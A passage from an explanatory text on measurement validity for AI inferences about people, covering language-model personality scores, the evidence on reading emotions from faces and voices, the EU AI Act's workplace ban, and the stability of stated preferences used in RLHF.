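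Ratings of public figures' personalities also tend to show a halo effect, in which judges rate people they like more favorably. In *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived* (2024), the same two researchers had predicted the public's ratings from how GPT-3 represents each name. How much the judges liked a person correlated .89 with their ratings of agreeableness and .82 with their ratings of both conscientiousness and emotional stability. After the researchers controlled for likability, age and gender, the accuracy of the predictions fell from .78–.88 to .53–.70 (both corrected for unreliability). The model therefore captured more than these three characteristics, but they accounted for much of its apparent knowledge of the five traits.

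None of this helps with a user who isn't described in the model's training data. Even for celebrities, a fairer test of inference would remove names and recognizable details from their interviews and compare the model's scores with self-reports or close friends' ratings.

### Why users' approval is weak evidence

Asking users whether their profile is accurate is a weak test of it, because people accept vague descriptions that fit nearly everyone as accurate accounts of themselves. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. For example, most introverts and most extraverts would agree with the statement "You enjoy company but sometimes need time alone." In a 1949 study, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and then gave them all the same description, taken largely from an astrology book, telling each student it was their individual result. On average, they rated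 its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

Participants in the Tartu study rated both their chatbot profile and their questionnaire profile at about 4 out of 5, although the two methods gave significantly different average scores for agreeableness and extraversion. People who approved of one profile also tended to approve of the other. The profiles were numerical scores with explanations, which are less vague than Forer's text, but few people can tell whether an extraversion score of 60 suits them better than one of 75.

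The ratings do suggest that users would find the profiles acceptable. To test whether users can recognize an accurate profile, Matšenas and colleagues would have needed a comparison, such as sham profiles or another participant's real profile. If people also rated a stranger's profile at 4, their approval would not be evidence of accuracy.

### What the inference adds to asking

A user can complete a ten-statement questionnaire in about a minute, so an inferred score has to offer something the questionnaire doesn't. A measure has incremental validity if it improves the prediction of some outcome beyond what other measures already predict.

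For example, suppose a questionnaire correlates .30 with how well people keep to a study plan, a model's score correlates .20 with it, and the two measures correlate .30 with each other. The questionnaire alone explains 9% of the variance in how well people keep to the plan. Adding the model's score raises this to 10.3%. If the two measures correlated .60, the model's score would add almost nothing, because the questionnaire would already capture nearly all of the score's useful information. A model that reproduced the questionnaire perfectly would have excellent convergent validity but no incremental validity, and would be worth using only to save people the minute it takes to fill out the questionnaire.

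The evidence on whether chatbots add anything to existing tests is mixed. In *Beyond Scales and Essays*, chatbot scores improved predictions of subjective health and perceived job performance beyond what questionnaires and short essays provided. Both outcomes were subjective, so a generally positive outlook could have affected them as well as the interview. In *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, a study of 159 people from Serbia and Montenegro, the chatbot's scores were less affected than the test scores by the wish to make a good impression. This is an advantage in hiring, but the chatbot's scores did not significantly predict real-world outcomes.

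An interview like the one in the Tartu study also takes more of the user's time than the questionnaire. Inference from existing conversations takes none, which makes it more attractive to developers, but judging by the 555 interviews and the Facebook posts, its scores may be much worse. When users can report a trait and have no reason to hide it, asking them is usually better.

### Whether a score means the same for everyone

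A measure is invariant across groups if people with the same level of the trait get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. A high correlation with a questionnaire doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model gives equally extraverted people an average of 3.4 out of 5 when they write in English and 3.0 when they write in German, perhaps because their German messages are more formal. The correlation could be .30 in both languages, so a developer who checked only correlations would miss the difference. But if the system treats everyone below 3.2 as introverted, it will misjudge far more of the people writing in German.

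A sign of the trait can also be informative in one group but not in another. Exclamation marks might indicate extraversion among older users but be mere habit among teenagers. The correlation between exclamation marks and extraversion would then differ between the groups, and adding a constant to the teenagers' scores would not correct for this.

Studies of a single population can't detect either fault. Marengo and colleagues found that both of their models rated users lower on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and higher on extraversion, than the users rated themselves. In a sample of mostly young Italians, such an error doesn't change the ranking of users if it is the same for everyone. If it is larger for Italians than for Americans, a comparison between the two countries would show a personality difference that doesn't exist. A larger sample doesn't remove this error, so even the group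 comparisons that a weak correlation allows depend on invariance.

A developer could check for the problem by comparing users from two groups who have the same questionnaire score and seeing whether the model rates one group higher. A gap would suggest the problem but not prove it, because the questionnaire may not be invariant either. People tend to rate themselves against those around them, and a translated statement can be easier to agree with than the original. A more direct test is to compare bilingual users' scores in their two languages. If the same people write about the same topics in both languages in the same week, their personality will hardly have changed, so a consistent difference between the scores must come from the language or from how the model processes it.

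## Choosing what an emotion reading is checked against

A personality score and a personality questionnaire are at least meant to measure the same thing. An emotion label can refer to three different things, and evidence about one may be useless for another. Suppose a support agent is furious with a caller but keeps her voice level, and the caller thinks she sounds bored. The label "angry" correctly describes what she feels, while "bored" correctly describes how she comes across to the caller. Whether either label counts as accurate depends on what the developer checks it against.

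### Felt, shown and perceived emotion

| | Question | Usual criterion | A use that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt | What state is the person in? | The person's own report | Offering support to a distressed user |
| Shown | What did the face, voice or wording do? | Trained coders, sound measurements | Captioning a film "(shouts)" |
| Perceived | What do other people think the person feels? | Observers' ratings | Coaching a speaker |

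People's facial expressions don't always match their feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on faces, describes two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes and is widely taken as a sign of genuine happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners made one in the first study, and 25 of 119 in the second. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

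Developers seldom have people's own reports of what they felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, note that programs that infer emotions from text rely heavily on labels from annotators who didn't write it. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, make the same point about large collections of recorded speech. A program trained on such labels learns to predict what annotators would choose, so even if it matches them 90% of the time, it may be a poor guide to what the writer or speaker felt.

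A program can also be accurate about facial movements without being accurate about emotions. According to Barrett and colleagues, programs that identify facial muscle movements match expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit pictures taken from the front. On more natural images in a 2017 contest, accuracy was below 83%. Even perfect accuracy on this task would not show that a program can tell what a person feels, only that it can distinguish movements such as a scowl and a smile.

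### Four conditions for reading a feeling from a face

Barrett and colleagues examined the popular belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a facial expression of their own. Someone who sees a scowl and concludes that a person is angry is making a reverse inference, from a sign back to its supposed cause. Barrett and colleagues argue that this is justified only if the sign strongly satisfies four criteria:

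- Reliability: angry people usually scowl. (This is what doctors call the sensitivity of a test, and has nothing to do with getting the same result twice.)
- Specificity: people who aren't angry seldom scowl.
- Generalizability: both of these hold in other studies, situations and cultures.
- Validity: the scowl really does justify a conclusion about the person's emotional state, which requires some independent way of knowing that state.

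The evidence on the first criterion is weak. In a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes on average. Under the thresholds that Barrett and colleagues adapted from earlier work, 70% is strong evidence of reliability and 20% to 39% is weak. People come much closer to the predicted faces when researchers ask them to pose an emotion, so a program that does well on posed photographs may have learned how people conventionally pose emotions.

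Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. As for generalizability, Scientific American's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an opinion article, points out that the wide-eyed gasp Americans associate with fear is a symbol of aggression in Melanesian culture. Researchers almost never address validity.

Barrett and colleagues accept that faces carry some information about emotion, since most of the predicted expressions occur more often than chance would produce. But they argue that the link is too loose, and depends too much on the situation, for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face alone.

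### Where the figures for scowling come from

Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's first author, has said publicly that angry people scowl about 25% of the time, in the Association for Psychological Science press release *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, and about 35% of the time, in the Scientific American article. The two figures seem to come from successive versions of one meta-analysis by the psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols.

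| Version | Predicted face made, average of six emotions | Range across emotions |
|---|---|---|
| As cited in the 2019 review's accepted manuscript (47 studies) | 19% | 15% to 25% |
| As cited in the published review (76 studies) | 22% | 11% to 35% |
| 2021 article, complete expressions only | 13% | |
| 2021 article, complete or partial expressions | 23% | |

The 25% is probably the top of the range in the manuscript. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) attributes the 35% to the 2021 article, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols), and explains that it counts partial scowls, in which people make only some of the movements. Complete scowls are presumably rarer. In the 2021 article, the average for all six emotions is only 13% when partial expressions don't count. Because the researchers added studies between versions and the 35% uses a looser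 criterion, the higher public figure doesn't mean that they found a stronger link between anger and scowling.

### What a scowl is worth

The probability that a scowling person is angry depends partly on how often people who aren't angry scowl and on how many people are angry, so neither 25% nor 35% is that probability.

Suppose that 35% of angry people scowl, that 10% of everyone else scowls, and that 5% of people are angry at a given moment. (The last two figures are invented.) Among 2,000 people, 100 are angry and 35 of them scowl. Of the other 1,900, 190 scowl because they are concentrating, squinting or in pain. A camera would find 225 scowling faces, and only 35 of them, about 16%, would belong to angry people:

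P(angry, given a scowl) = (.35 × .05) / (.35 × .05 + .10 × .95) ≈ .16

A scowl is evidence of anger, since it raises the probability from 5% to 16%. But a system that labeled every scowling person angry would be wrong about five times out of six, and it would miss 65 of every 100 angry people.

Context can change the result more than the face does. Suppose the camera is recording customers who are disputing a bill, and 40% of them are angry. With the same rates of scowling, 70% of those who scowl are angry. Context can also change the rates. If a quarter of the calm customers scowl because they are trying to read small print, only 48% of those who scowl are angry, little more than the 40% the system could have assumed without a camera.

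The assumed 10% matters a lot. If calm people scowled as often as angry ones, a scowl would be no evidence of anger, and if they scowled more often, it would be evidence against anger. Barrett reports a false-positive rate of 48% for scowls in photographs of professional actors. The actors were all portraying dramatic scenes, so the rate among people in everyday life is probably much lower, but few studies have measured it.

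The actors' photographs come from *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021). The photographer had given each actor a detailed scenario, such as a woman confronting a lover who has rejected her. One group of volunteers rated the emotions in 604 scenarios, another rated the faces alone, and a third rated each face together with its scenario. Only the poses for fear, happiness and surprise matched the predicted expressions with even moderate reliability and specificity. Ratings of the face and scenario together were closer to ratings of the scenario alone than to ratings of the face alone. Observers seem to read much of the emotion from the situation, so annotators who see only a cropped face may be judging something quite different from what a person in the room would see.

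### The case for richer regularities

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, dispute Durán and Fernández-Dols's interpretation of their results and read them more favorably, without reanalyzing them. They point out that the association between emotions and predicted faces is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. Barrett replies that an effect can be large by that standard and still allow many mistakes about individuals.

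Both points are correct. In the 2021 article, the average correlation between the intensity of an emotion and the intensity of its predicted expression is .30, which is a respectable result for a theory about why people make facial expressions. The better correlations between language models' personality scores and questionnaires are about as strong, and correlations of this size are of little use for judging one person.

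A different objection is that a single facial pose is too narrow a test. Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, in *Debate*, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, but argue that people signal them through a combination of face, gaze, voice, posture and touch, and through how the signals unfold over time. In support of regularity across cultures, Alan Cowen and colleagues applied machine learning to millions of online videos and found that 16 kinds of expression occur in similar social contexts around the world. (Bownds (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, reprints the abstract.)

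Barrett's main criticism of the video study is that its criterion was raters' judgments. English-speaking raters in India labeled the training clips by choosing from a list of emotion words, and they could see the scene around each face. Nobody knew what the people in the videos felt, so the program learned which emotions the raters perceived. A worldwide pattern in what such raters would perceive is an interesting discovery, and developers could use it to predict observers' impressions, but it doesn't establish what a smiling person feels.

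Richer signals could still improve these systems. Suppose a program combining face, voice and posture detected 70% of angry people, enough to count as strong reliability, and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others. If 5% of people were angry, its "angry" label would be right 42% of the time, well above the earlier 16% but still wrong more often than not.

### Asking the person who had the emotion

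A few studies have compared observers' labels with the person's own. Li and colleagues collected 729 recent posts from 123 American social media users, who marked every emotion each of their posts expressed, choosing from a list of 27 or "neutral". Six annotators then labeled each post, three who matched the author in age group, gender and race and three who differed in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task. The researchers combined each group's labels by majority vote.

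| Who labeled the posts | Precision: share of chosen labels that the author also chose | Recall: share of the author's labels that they found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | .38 | .29 | .32 |
| Annotators different from the author | .36 | .24 | .28 |
| Language models | .38 | .50 | .40 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The models beat the human annotators on most emotions, although annotators similar to the author did as well or better on grief, sadness and curiosity. The models' advantage was almost entirely in recall. They found more of the emotions that authors had marked, but the labels they chose were no more likely to be right. Part of the gap may come from the voting rule, which counts a label only if two of three people pick it from a list of 28 similar words, and the models agreed with one another more than people did.

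Agreement with the author's own label was best when the author had named the feeling, with words such as "happy" or "thank you". It was poor for a post introducing a pet dove, which the author had marked as love, excitement and optimism. Many authors also chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made hardly any difference.

In this study, people marked what each of their own posts expressed, which is not quite the same as what they felt. Someone can write a cheerful post on a miserable day and correctly mark it as joyful. The study therefore compares intended expression with perceived expression, and the gap between perceived and felt emotion could be wider.

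A dataset in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to recording what people felt, because its writers described real events that had made them feel a particular emotion, such as "A housemate came at me with a knife" for fear. Other people who read the descriptions and chose from 13 options picked the writer's emotion about 50% of the time. Ten fairly small language models were right about 40% of the time or more, compared with about 7% by chance. Some errors are understandable, since "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labeled pride but joy would be a reasonable guess.

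Tak and colleagues mainly studied how models reach their answers. They located the layers in which a model determines the emotion and changed its answers by altering its internal calculations. Such work can show that a label depends on the emotional content of the text rather than on an accident of the prompt, but not that the text reflects the writer's feelings. The researchers also restricted their analysis to examples where the model's label already matched the writer's.

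### When the voice sounds excited and the speaker is calm

El-Tawil and colleagues ran a similar comparison on speech. They trained models on observers' ratings of 237 hours of podcasts and tested them on two other collections, MuSE and IEMOCAP, which had ratings from both observers and the speakers themselves. In MuSE, people gave unscripted monologues and rated their own state right after each one. In IEMOCAP, actors performed conversations and rated themselves later while watching the recordings. The ratings covered valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited).

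The table gives concordance correlations for the model that works from sound. A concordance correlation is like an ordinary correlation, but it also falls when one set of ratings is consistently higher or more spread out than the other.

| | Model and observers | Model and speakers | Observers and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, activation | .48 | .03 | −.18 |
| MuSE, valence | .42 | .26 | .35 |
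| IEMOCAP, activation | .61 | .53 | .56 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | .45 | .42 | .78 |

The first row matters most to anyone who builds voice software. The model predicted moderately well how excited observers would think a speaker was, but it could not predict how excited speakers said they were. The observers couldn't either, so a model that matched their ratings perfectly would also have failed. Models that used transcripts did little better on activation, with a best result of .13, although they reached .34 on valence.

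The acted conversations gave much better results, but a developer shouldn't expect similar results in practice, because actors try to make emotions visible. The actors also rated themselves while watching their own performances, so their self-reports were partly observations of how they looked and sounded.

Agreement about valence was much higher when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, score the personal significance of each recording from 1 to 5. On the recordings with the top score, the same model's valence estimates correlated .8 with speakers' reports in MuSE and .7 in IEMOCAP. At the two lowest levels the figures were near zero and about .25. This is promising because it suggests that a system could learn to identify when its readings are reliable. But since one model produced both the significance scores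 and the best estimates, a high score may partly mean that the recording was easy for that model to interpret. The researchers checked a tenth of the scores for obvious errors and recommend that experts rate significance in future work.

### How far to trust self-report

Self-report can also be wrong. A person has to notice an emotion and find a word for it. Someone can be in a bad mood for hours without noticing until a friend points it out, and people with alexithymia have difficulty putting feelings into words. A rating made the day after a conversation may also differ from one made right after it because of memory.

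No instrument measures emotions the way a thermometer measures temperature. Barrett and colleagues report that skin conductance, a measure of sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and that patterns of brain activity that distinguish emotions in one study tend not to reappear in the next. Researchers looking for a bodily signature of anger also need to know who is angry, and they usually find out by asking. Barrett and colleagues therefore warn that what researchers call accuracy is often only agreement between human judgments.

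A person's own report is still the best available criterion for a claim about their feelings, if they have no reason to hide those feelings. When a user says they aren't frustrated, the system has no better evidence to the contrary, and acting on its own reading would probably annoy them. To collect good reports, a developer could ask a sample of users one plain question right after the exchange that produced the label, and let them answer "not sure".

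### When observers are the right judges

For some purposes, an emotion reading should be checked against observers' judgments. A candidate practicing for a job interview, for example, wants to know whether she would sound nervous to interviewers, even if she feels calm. A model trained on observers' judgments suits this purpose even if it fails to predict how she feels.

The developer still has to choose the right observers. If engineers in Berlin will conduct the interview, ratings from American crowd workers may be misleading. Annotators' backgrounds made a small but measurable difference in Li and colleagues' study. The observers should also have the same context as the real audience. Feedback should describe an impression, such as "seven of ten listeners thought you sounded impatient", rather than a state, such as "you were impatient". The impression is easy to check and gives the speaker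 something to work on, even if she was only in a hurry.

### Scoring the tone of call-center workers

Some call centers use software to score how workers sound in conversations. The scores can affect a worker's coaching, bonus or job, so it matters what they measure.

An employer would usually justify the scores by saying that customers shouldn't have to deal with rude staff, which makes the caller's impression the criterion. Annotators who hear a short clip are a poor substitute, because they wouldn't know if an agent was speaking loudly for a caller who is hard of hearing. If the employer reads a score as a sign that a worker is angry or disengaged, that is a claim about feelings, and El-Tawil and colleagues' results give little reason to believe it. Self-report can't support the claim here, since workers who could lose a bonus for being irritated won't admit to it.

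False alarms are a problem even for a good detector. Suppose that callers would find an agent rude in 20 of 1,000 calls, and that the software catches 80% of those calls and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 16 rude calls and 49 acceptable ones, so about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. If the software also mistakes an accent for irritation, some workers will receive far more than their share of false flags. Real detectors may also be less consistent. In Krzemińska and colleagues' call-center recordings, emotion scores changed most when a model processed the same audio again.

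Workers can also learn to raise their scores in ways that make the service worse. An agent who knows that the software gives a bright tone a higher score can use one with a caller who is reporting a death in the family. An employer who wants to know how customers feel about a call could ask them, and could have a person listen to any call before it counts against a worker.

### What European law forbids

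Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Guidelines that the European Commission published the same month interpret these exceptions narrowly. Monitoring employees' general stress levels, for example, doesn't qualify. Detecting a pilot's or driver's fatigue needs no exception, because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions.

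Under the guidelines, a call center may not use voice analysis to track its agents' emotions, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking callers' anger, for instance to help agents cope. The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training, which could include the speaking coach, as long as the results don't reach the personnel department or affect the person's job.

The lawmakers' reasons are partly about validity. Recital 44, which explains the ban, raises serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems and lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability among their main shortcomings. These correspond to the first three of Barrett and colleagues' four criteria. The recital also cites discrimination, intrusion into people's rights, and the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and students.

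These other reasons would still apply if the technology worked perfectly. An employer who could read every worker's feelings correctly would arguably be more intrusive than one who guessed, and the Act would still forbid the practice. The exceptions don't depend on accuracy either, since a medical purpose doesn't make a face easier to read. A developer therefore can't treat legal permission as evidence that a label is valid, or the ban as proof that emotion recognition can never work.

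The ban also leaves out the many systems that don't use biometric data. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as faces, voices and ways of typing, and the Commission's guidelines limit the ban in the same way. It therefore doesn't cover a workplace chatbot that labels an employee "frustrated" from the words of a message alone, although the studies of written posts and event descriptions found that readers and models often choose a different emotion from the one the writer reported.

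## Checking that a stated preference is one the person holds

A user who tells a chatbot that they aren't frustrated is describing a state they were already in, but a user asked whether they prefer bullet points or paragraphs may never have thought about it and may make up their mind while answering. The answer is sincere, but a system that stores "prefers bullet points" treats it as a preference the user already had and will still have next week.

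Developers of language models depend on people's stated preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's responses or choose between pairs of them, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these judgments. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### Opinions that people don't have

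In the late 1950s, researchers interviewed the same Americans several times over four years, repeating their questions about government policy. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on a typical question only about 13 out of 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, roughly two years apart. Random answers would have produced 10 out of 20. Answers were least stable on the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing. Converse suspected that many people had never thought about this subject before the interview and would not think about it again until the next one. He named such unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

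The same people were much more consistent about which party they supported, so the interviews could detect a settled view where one existed. Some people may also have changed their minds about policy over the two years.

Agreement of 13 in 20 could arise in different ways. Perhaps 30% of people had a fixed opinion and the other 70% answered at random, with half of the random group matching by chance (30% + 35% = 65%). Or perhaps everyone leaned one way and gave their favored answer about 77% of the time. Even a third interview could not separate these explanations, because under both, 47.5% of people would give the same answer three times. The difference matters for a system that stores answers, since most of them would reveal nothing about the person's preference in the first case, while each would be weak evidence of it in the second.

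Random answers do limited harm when there are many raters. Suppose 100 people compare two responses, 60 of them have no preference and split evenly, and the other 40 favor response A by 30 to 10. Response A still wins, by 60 to 40, but a three-to-one preference looks like a narrow one. A user model is based on only one person's answers, so a single random answer can be recorded as that person's preference.

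### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

Some inconsistent answers follow a pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets had almost the same average payoff ($3.95 and $3.94).

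The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the 173 students (73%) asked a higher price for the riskier one. Students rarely chose the riskier bet and then asked more for the safer one. They had rated the preferences they later reversed as just as strong as the ones they didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

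Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, whereas a choice provides no such starting point. They also found reversals among 14 students who played for real money, and they repeated the study in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

Asking the same question again would not necessarily expose a reversal, because a person's choices and prices can each be consistent and still contradict each other. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, one student had chosen the safer bet three times out of three but had priced the riskier bet higher every time, at 500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 each time for the safer one.

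Results like these led psychologists to think that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A constructed preference can still be informative. The student did favor the safer bet when choosing, but a system that learned only from his prices would have predicted the wrong choice.

Ratings and choices also diverge when people judge chatbot responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of responses. The two methods agreed on only 40.6% of the pairs, with "equal" as a possible verdict. Most disagreements involved a tie under one method and a winner under the other, but on 14% of the 500 pairs the two methods gave opposite winners. When both methods gave a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. The ratings and choices seem to have come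 from different annotators, so some of the divergence is ordinary disagreement between people. Even so, a team that wants to predict choices should collect them directly rather than infer them from ratings.

Asking people to explain their answers is not a reliable check. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot responses and then justify their choices. The justification page secretly showed the rejected response instead of the chosen one 200 times. In 91% of these cases, participants did not object, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference, although this doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, since the swap came afterwards.

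### Sorting ratings by what they reflect

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF developers should check whether a rating expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with other people's ratings. They distinguish four kinds of response. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and each shows one person rating the same reply on different occasions.

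| Kind of response | What it reflects | Example, with ratings out of 100 | Share of 44 inconsistent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
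| Measurement artifact | Inattention or confusion about the task | A response that merely repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | Agreement with a user's statement about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct their preferences, and fixing the task where it confuses people. Only genuine preferences should serve as ordinary training data.

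They propose four checks to tell these responses apart. A developer can repeat an item later, since a changed answer suggests that the person had no settled preference. Rewording the item without changing its meaning shows whether people are reacting to particular words, and showing two responses in the opposite order shows whether people are choosing by position. The developer can also compare a person's answers to related items, which should fit together if the person has a coherent view. None of these checks would detect a failure of invariance in which someone always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "supportive".

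The 44 cases in the table came from the repetition check. In each case, one person scored the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, more than once, and the scores were at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points.

To test the effect of rewording, the researchers took three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

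A further analysis measured each person's consistency within themes such as self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of a random set of the same person's ratings

A value near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as they do overall. On average, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

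### How much the results establish

The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They don't report how many identical items people rated consistently. In a broader count, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) had inconsistent ratings. But in 70 of those pairs the prompts matched and the responses didn't, and people can sensibly give different scores to different responses.

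The researchers also relied on their own judgment to sort the 44 cases. They classified a case as a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about the content. This rule partly explains why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that category. But someone who gave a greeting 10 points one day and 100 another may have been comparing it with other responses they had just seen. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that no one can tell from ratings alone what a person was thinking.

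Similar prompts are not always equivalent either. Annotators gave the first reactor prompt an average of 79.6 and the second 64.7, so many of them may have seen a real difference between ignoring alarms and seeking more power. A pair about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence, because 22% of people rated its two versions more than 30 points apart even though the averages were nearly equal (48.2 and 49.3).

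The result about harm verdicts is the weakest, because it is based on how much an annotator's ratings vary within a theme, not on whether the annotator would repeat them. A careful annotator might give mild prompts about self-harm a 20 and severe ones a 90, and would do the same next month. This person could score as less consistent under the formula than someone who gives every such prompt a 90. Removing "inconsistent" annotators may therefore remove some who make finer distinctions, which would make the verdicts stricter but no more valid.

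It is also unclear which comparison the 18.6% describes. According to an appendix, counting only the consistent annotators flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and counting only the inconsistent ones flipped it on 11. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the combined 28 is 18.6% of about 150. Counting only a random half of the annotators would also flip some close verdicts, but the appendix doesn't give that number.

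One could also object that developers can handle unstable ratings with statistical models of noise, which can already allow for less reliable annotators and items that are harder to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise model would blur the difference between answers that contain no information and answers that are informative only under a particular wording. They add that the noise in their data leans toward leniency, which a standard model handles badly. A richer model could include a term for lenient annotators, so the second reply isn't decisive. The first is stronger. If each person judges each item only once, no model can reliably tell a random answer from an unusual but settled preference, so someone has to collect repeated judgments.

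Errors in a large dataset average out only if they are random, and a misleading word can push most people in the same direction. It also matters which choices contain the errors. Wu trained reward models on human choices after deliberately reversing some of them. When the reversed choices were the 30% in which the two responses were closest, the models learned almost nothing. When they were the 30% with the clearest winners, the models still learned most of what they would have otherwise. People are also least likely to have a firm preference when the two responses are close.

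Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings, and probably accounts for some cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. They agree that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in RLHF data, or whether filtering the ratings produces better models. But their examples show that one rating may not predict what the same person would say on another day, which is enough reason to test for inconsistency.

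### Asking again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) ran this test on preferences that matter directly for user models. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one response drew on stored memories about the person and the other didn't. Participants could rate either response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

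Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers.

| First judgment | Preferred the same response again | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 60% to 84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41% to 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 57% to 77% |

The confidence intervals are wide but probably still too narrow, because they treat all 75 judgments as independent when ten people made them. Strong preferences appear more stable than slight ones, as one would expect, but with so few judgments the gap could be due to chance.

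The figure for slight preferences may also exaggerate how much people's opinions changed, since someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" presumably counted as inconsistent. Even so, about a quarter of the strong preferences changed within three days. The researchers used only strong preferences to test their model.

### Using self-agreement as a yardstick

A product team can build the same check into its own research. To find out whether "prefers short answers" is a label worth storing, it could show users a short and a long answer to the same question, ask which they would rather receive, and repeat a small share of the pairs a few days later with the order of the answers reversed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 5%, this adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation task.

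They also recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which is realistic for paid annotators but not for most users. If one person gives the same answer on 70% of 20 repeats, the margin of error is still about 20 percentage points. A team can instead pool repeats from many users to estimate how stable a type of preference is. Four hundred repeats, each from a different user, would reduce the margin to about 4.5 points.

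The team should also ask some questions in more than one way. A user who says yes to both "Do you like short answers?" and "Do you like detailed answers?" may tend to agree with whatever is asked, or may want different lengths for different questions. In either case, the first yes is not enough to conclude that the user generally prefers short answers.

Users also need a "no preference" option, because without it the team would record a preference for people who don't have one. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of responses and could call a tie. In 63% of the disagreements between two annotators, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. The team should therefore count switches between a side and "no preference" separately from switches between opposite sides. Some users will choose "no preference" to save effort, so the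 test should include a few pairs with an obvious winner. It can also include pairs of identical responses, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did to check whether annotators were paying attention.

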